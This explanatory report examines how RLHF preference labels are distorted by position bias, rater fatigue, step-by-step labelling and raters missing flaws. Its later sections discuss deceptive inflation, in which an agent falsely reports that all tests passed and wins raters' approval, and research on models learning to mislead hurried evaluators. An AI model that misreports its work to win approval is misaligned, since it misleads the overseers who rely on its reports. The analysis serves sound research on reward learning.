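When a paid rater prefers the worse of two AI answers, that mistake becomes a training example, which can influence a model's answers to many other people. However, a training set contains thousands of labels, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The harm from the placement of evidence therefore depends on whether it pushes many labels the same way.

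Developers call training with such labels reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### From a choice to a score

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how the chip maker NVIDIA built a public collection of labels. A contractor gave each question and its two answers to three to five people. Each rater scored both answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The rater then compared them on a scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better" and explained the choice. Raters could reject both answers as invalid but could not declare a tie. The researchers averaged the three most similar comparison ratings for each pair. They dropped pairs where even those three differed widely or where the average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

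The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for answers A and B. The gap r_A − r_B is the logarithm of the odds that A wins, so equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 0.5 gives 62%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

During training, the reward model scores both answers in each pair, and the penalty for that pair is −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer). The penalty is 0.47 if the chosen answer scores 0.5 higher than the rejected one, and 0.97 if it scores 0.5 lower. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty, so answers that resemble the chosen ones come to score higher.

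*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains that developers usually assume each label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population of raters. If raters tend to favor the response on one side of the screen, the label depends partly on the layout.

### Adding a constant for the side

A lean towards one side fits into the formula as a constant, b:

P(second answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₂ − r₁ + b))

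b is positive when the bias favours the second answer and negative when it favours the first. Suppose one answer is better by 0.5, so that 62% of unbiased raters would choose it. The table shows how often raters choose it under a small and a large bias, and the score gap a reward model would learn from those choices.

| Where the better answer appears | Wins with b = 0.13 | Inferred gap | Wins with b = 1 | Inferred gap |
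|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always second | 65% | 0.63 | 82% | 1.50 |
| Always first | 59% | 0.37 | 38% | −0.50 |
| Each side half the time | 62% | 0.50 | 60% | 0.40 |

With random sides, the small bias has almost no effect. The large bias still shrinks the inferred gap from 0.5 to 0.4, because the formula flattens out at high probabilities, so the better answer gains less when shown second than it loses when shown first. The better answer still comes out ahead. With fixed sides, a large bias can make the worse answer look better, and collecting more labels would not help.

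A reward model of this kind scores each answer separately, without information about which side it appeared on. If the sides are random, nothing in an answer's text predicts the lean, so the model can't learn it. But if a developer always shows the old model's answer on the left and the new model's on the right, the reward model would associate the lean with features that distinguish the new model's answers, such as longer paragraphs or more headings. The developer couldn't subtract b afterwards either, because in those data a preference for the right-hand side looks the same as a preference for the new model.

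### How far human raters lean

People can have a strong side bias when nothing else distinguishes the options. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes an experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. In the formula, that ratio corresponds to a b of about 1.4 with a quality difference of zero.

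The lean in NVIDIA's labels is much smaller. Raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and the remaining pairs had an average preference of zero. The odds of preferring the second answer are therefore 1.14, which gives a b of 0.13 if side bias explains the whole difference. There were roughly 9,100 pairs, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

Wang and colleagues suggest two other explanations for the lean toward the second answer: the answer raters read later may have made a stronger impression (a recency effect), or stronger models may have supplied more of the second answers. Most of the lean came from slight preferences, where the second answer won 18.5% to 14.8%. A side bias would produce this pattern because it mainly affects close calls, but so would second answers that were slightly better.

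The separate helpfulness ratings show a similar gap, with the second answer rated higher in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%. Raters saw both answers together, so position could have influenced these ratings too. If different people had rated each answer alone, the gap would be good evidence that the second answers tended to come from stronger models. Showing some raters the same pairs in reverse order would also have distinguished an effect of position from a difference between the models.

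An older study, *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023), did reverse the order. In it, 75 crowd workers compared answers from language models. Each worker saw 15 pairs twice, once in each order, and had to click one button to open answer A and then another to open answer B. The researchers counted a judgement as biased if the worker chose the same position both times. The rate of biased judgements was 0.20 for the workers and 0.32 for Vicuna, a language model of the time.

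The published human rate of 0.20 is not clear evidence of side bias, because random choices would produce a higher rate. Someone choosing at random, and shown each pair in both orders, would pick the first answer both times in about a quarter of pairs and the second answer both times in another quarter. The published figure also covers only the higher of the rates for the two positions. If the other rate was also close to 0.20, the workers were inconsistent without favouring either position, but if it was 0.05, they strongly favoured one.

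Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because their raters compared answers from much weaker models. Answers from two strong models may be harder to tell apart, which would give the side an answer appears on more influence even if b stayed the same.

### Newer evidence on human raters

The human data from 2026 concern related weaknesses rather than side bias itself. Wu asked 50 people to each compare 20 pairs of AI answers, with the left-right order randomized. After some choices, the next page showed the selected answer and asked the participant to justify it. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer under a heading that labeled it as their choice. Participants did not object to 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

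In one case, a participant chose an answer that explained why Lucifer is known as the morning star. The next page showed an answer that wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised that answer as specific and accurate.

The 91% may overstate how often swaps went unnoticed. A swap counted as detected only if the participant wrote that this was not the answer they had chosen, and 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness. Participants also could not look back at the two answers. But a labelling company would receive the same data from someone who noticed and said nothing as from someone who did not notice. The experiment suggests that many preferences between unfamiliar answers are weak, and a side bias would matter most when preferences are weak.

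Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether labels are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They propose, among other checks, randomising the order of presentation to see whether a rater's judgements stay the same. In two existing datasets, they found that inconsistency was common and pushed ratings in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. These figures don't isolate the effect of which side a response appears on, but they show that inconsistent raters can change the outcome as well as add noise.

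Survey research gives a rough idea of what to expect. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) summarises earlier work in which the order of response options usually had a modest effect on people. That work recorded recency (a preference for later options) more often than primacy (a preference for earlier ones), and NVIDIA's labels lean the same way.

Randomising the order of answers is now a common precaution. For example, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a check on 150 pairs of answers in which three people saw the answers in random order and AI judges saw each pair in both orders. Random order protects the overall result from position bias, but researchers can measure that bias only if they also compare how often people chose each side.

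That comparison has to use the sides the raters saw. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) reports that people preferred the second answer almost exactly 50% of the time, but the researchers had reshuffled the answers in existing datasets after people had judged them. Reshuffling would have produced that figure however biased the raters were.

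### AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people as judges, and they can easily show a model the same pair of answers in both orders. Wedgwood and colleagues gave 27,734 pairs to three models, all since replaced by newer ones. GPT-5.1 chose the second answer 53.1% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 52.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.2%. The first two figures are close to the 53.3% in NVIDIA's human labels, not counting ties. To limit the effect of such a preference, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, presented each pair to AI judges in both orders and averaged how often the judges agreed with people.

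Some specialised models show far larger position effects. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested reward models that read both answers together and so can learn to favour one position. On a test of which answer follows instructions better, RRM-7B scored 75.8% with the answers in one order and 29.6% with the order flipped.

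With mixed orders, RRM-7B scored 51.0%, about the same as guessing. Mixing the orders removed the advantage of one side, but the model's choices then gave almost no information about which answer was better. RRM-7B was the extreme case, and the other models' scores changed by 1 to 5 points on the same test. The score of the researchers' own model, trained on answers in random order, changed by 1.0 point.

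Position also matters when a judge scores a single answer. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, asked six open models to choose a score from a list of five descriptions, and rotated the list so that each score appeared equally often in each place. An unbiased judge would pick each place 20% of the time. When scoring summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last place 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first. Reordering the list changed which of several answers scored highest for 15% to 41% of prompts. Averaging over a few random orders removed much of the error. This takes little compute with a model, but paying human raters to score each answer several times would be expensive.

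### Where in the answer the flaw was

A preference label also doesn't record where in an answer the rater found a problem. If a rater rejects a 20-step solution because of a mistake at step 14, the label shows only that the solution lost. The reward model needs many other pairs to learn that the mistake was the reason, rather than the solution's length or tone. If most raters stop reading closely after step 10, the labels will contain little information about later mistakes, and the data won't show that this information is missing.

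Step-by-step labels record where a solution first goes wrong. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people mark each step of a mathematical solution as good, bad or neutral, stopping at the first bad one. The reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of test problems, choosing from many attempts at each. A model trained only on whether the final answer was right did so for 72.4%. The comparison doesn't show how much human raters miss when they give one label for a whole solution, because the second model learned from automatic checks of the final answer and the two models had different training sets.

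Stopping at the first error saves labour, and in mathematics it loses little, because later steps usually depend on the mistake. But it creates a position effect. If each step has a 5% chance of being wrong, raters who catch every error would reach step 20 in only 38% of solutions (0.95¹⁹) and step 140 in fewer than one in a thousand, so the reward model would be trained on plenty of early steps and hardly any late ones.

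Stopping at the first error would be a serious problem when labeling the work of agents, which often make a harmless mistake and recover. In the billing example, a rater who marked a mistyped command at step 12 as the first error would never label the failed test command at step 140. Raters could instead continue past errors that the agent corrects, though they would then have to judge which errors those are.

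### One rating for a whole sequence

People who rate a whole sequence don't simply average their opinions of its parts. In Müller's *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), 33 participants watched sequences of ten images from railway scenes, in which red marks showed the people a simulated AI had detected. Participants rated the AI's performance on each image from 0 to 100, then watched the sequence again and rated its performance overall.

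| The simulated AI's performance | Average of the image ratings | Rating of the whole sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Detected everyone | 95.4 | 95.0 |
| Missed people who were hard to see | 74.5 | 66.2 |
| Missed people in plain sight | 69.0 | 53.9 |

The rating method made no difference when the AI made no errors, but whole-sequence ratings were lower when it missed someone. These ratings also varied little with the length of the error once it reached three images. Sequences with a miss in only two images averaged 68.9, while those with a miss in three, in four to nine or in all ten averaged between 55 and 58. A low overall rating therefore did not distinguish an error that lasted three images from one that lasted ten.

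The missed person's position affected ratings even more. When the person was hard to see, participants gave the AI an average rating of 36.3 for missing someone on the tracks just in front of the train, and 81.9 for missing someone far away and off the tracks. Participants knew that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not assess danger. Yet a single rating combined how well the AI had done its job with how much the mistake might matter, and a reward model trained on such ratings could not separate the two.

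The participants always rated the ten images first, so they had already examined every error before they gave an overall rating. People who give only one rating might overlook brief errors and be more lenient. The results are better evidence of how people weigh errors than of whether they notice them. They suggest that asking reviewers to rate each step could make their overall verdicts milder or harsher, depending on what they would otherwise have missed. Müller also didn't test whether an error early in a sequence counts for more than a late one.

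### The order of tasks in a rater's session

Raters label many pairs in a row, and the fiftieth may get less attention than the first. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during a session systematically distort labels, and that this distortion carries over to the trained model. The paper proposes a way to audit for the distortion but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

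Some evidence of position effects comes from questionnaires. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025), which examines websites that match voters with parties, reports that people often skip later questions or answer them less thoughtfully. Raters can't skip a close comparison as easily if their task has no tie option, and a careless choice looks the same in the data as a careful one.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a tired rater who barely reads the answers would behave roughly as if they were equal in quality, so the position term b would have more influence on her choices. With a b of 0.13, she would choose the second answer 53% of the time. Randomizing which side each answer appears on would turn that bias into noise, and shuffling the pairs would spread the noise evenly across them, as with a moderation queue. If the safety-related pairs always came last, the reward model would learn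 least about them.

### When raters miss the problem

Randomizing the side on which each response appears can't correct for a flaw that most raters miss. Suppose raters compare two agents' work on the billing fault. One agent admits that it couldn't run the tests, and the other falsely claims that all tests passed. Suppose also that raters who notice the false claim choose the honest agent 90% of the time, while those who don't notice choose it only 40% of the time because the other report makes the work sound more complete. If n is the share of raters who notice, the honest agent wins 0.4 + 0.5n of the comparisons.

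| Share who notice the false claim | Honest agent wins | Inferred gap in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 20% | 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 45% | −0.20 |

The first two rows use the invented rates from the start of this report, for evidence in the agent's report and at step 140. Moving the evidence from the agent's report to step 140 turns a clear preference for honesty into no preference. At a rate of 10%, training would reward the false claim, and collecting more labels would only confirm the 45%.

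In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang and colleagues give a general theory of reward learning from raters who see only part of what happened. They assume that these raters form beliefs about the rest and choose between two runs by how good they believe each one was. The reward model then learns this perceived value, and training produces an agent that maximises it.

For example, suppose a working repair is worth 10 and a broken one is worth 0. A careful agent repairs the software in 70% of its runs and reports failure in the rest, so the average true value of its runs is 7. A confident agent succeeds in half of its runs but always reports success, so its average is 5. Raters see only the reports and believe that 90% of reported successes are real.

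- The careful agent reports success in 70% of runs, so raters value it at 0.7 × 9 = 6.3.
- The confident agent reports success every time, so raters value it at 9.

Training would favour the confident agent, although the careful one does better work. This is mainly because raters can't tell the two agents' success reports apart, and only the careful agent ever reports a failure. The raters' optimism matters less. If they saw equal numbers of runs from both agents and knew the exact share of reported successes that were real, about 71%, they would still value the confident agent at 7.1 and the careful one at 4.9.

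Giving raters access to the record would change this if they looked at it often enough. Suppose they learn the truth in a fraction c of runs and believe 90% of reported successes in the rest. The careful agent's value is then 6.3 + 0.7c, and the confident agent's is 9 − 4c. The careful agent has the higher value only if c is above 57%, so a link to the transcript would not be enough if most raters ignored it.

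Lang and colleagues call the confident agent's behaviour deceptive inflation, because it makes raters overestimate the work. They also describe overjustification, in which an agent gives up some real quality to correct raters' unduly low opinion of its work. For example, an agent might spend time printing reassuring test results that the user doesn't need, because raters undervalue work they can't see. Under the theory's assumptions, if training produces an agent that is worse than the best available one, that agent must show at least one of these behaviours. Developers who know exactly what raters see and how raters form beliefs can sometimes correct for the missing information, but in other cases the labels don't contain enough information to recover the raters' real preferences.

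### More persuasive answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave human evaluators only a few minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long text, or each solution to a programming task. After training, the models convinced people more often but didn't give more correct answers. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task.

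In 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported serious bugs in the code for Wen and colleagues' experiments, which they thought had made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment, they didn't find support for the original claim. They did not dispute the broader argument that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people. That argument still has theoretical support, but the original figures are not a reliable guide to how large the effect is.

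Wu tested how wrong labels affect a reward model by flipping some of the labels in a dataset of 160,800 comparisons. Flipping 10% at random lowered the model's accuracy on new pairs by only 0.9 points. The average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected answers shrank faster, halving at about 16% wrong labels for a small model and about 33% for a larger one.

The formula suggests why accuracy is slow to change. If 70% of raters prefer the better answer and a fault flips one label in ten, the share of labels favoring it falls to 66%. The better answer still wins, so a test that counts only wins shows no change, but the inferred gap drops from 0.85 to 0.66.

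Label errors did far more damage in close comparisons. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps erased nearly all of what the reward model had learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Side bias also acts mainly on close pairs, but a bias of b = 0.13 changes only about 3 labels in 100 even when the answers are equally good, and randomizing which side each answer appears on makes those changes cancel out. Overlooked flaws probably do more harm, because they consistently push labels towards the same kind of answer.

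The damage can also be hard to see during training. Wu had reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers and used a reward model trained on the original labels to check their choices. The answers chosen by a reward model trained with half the labels flipped were no better than random ones. But that model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the answers were improving.
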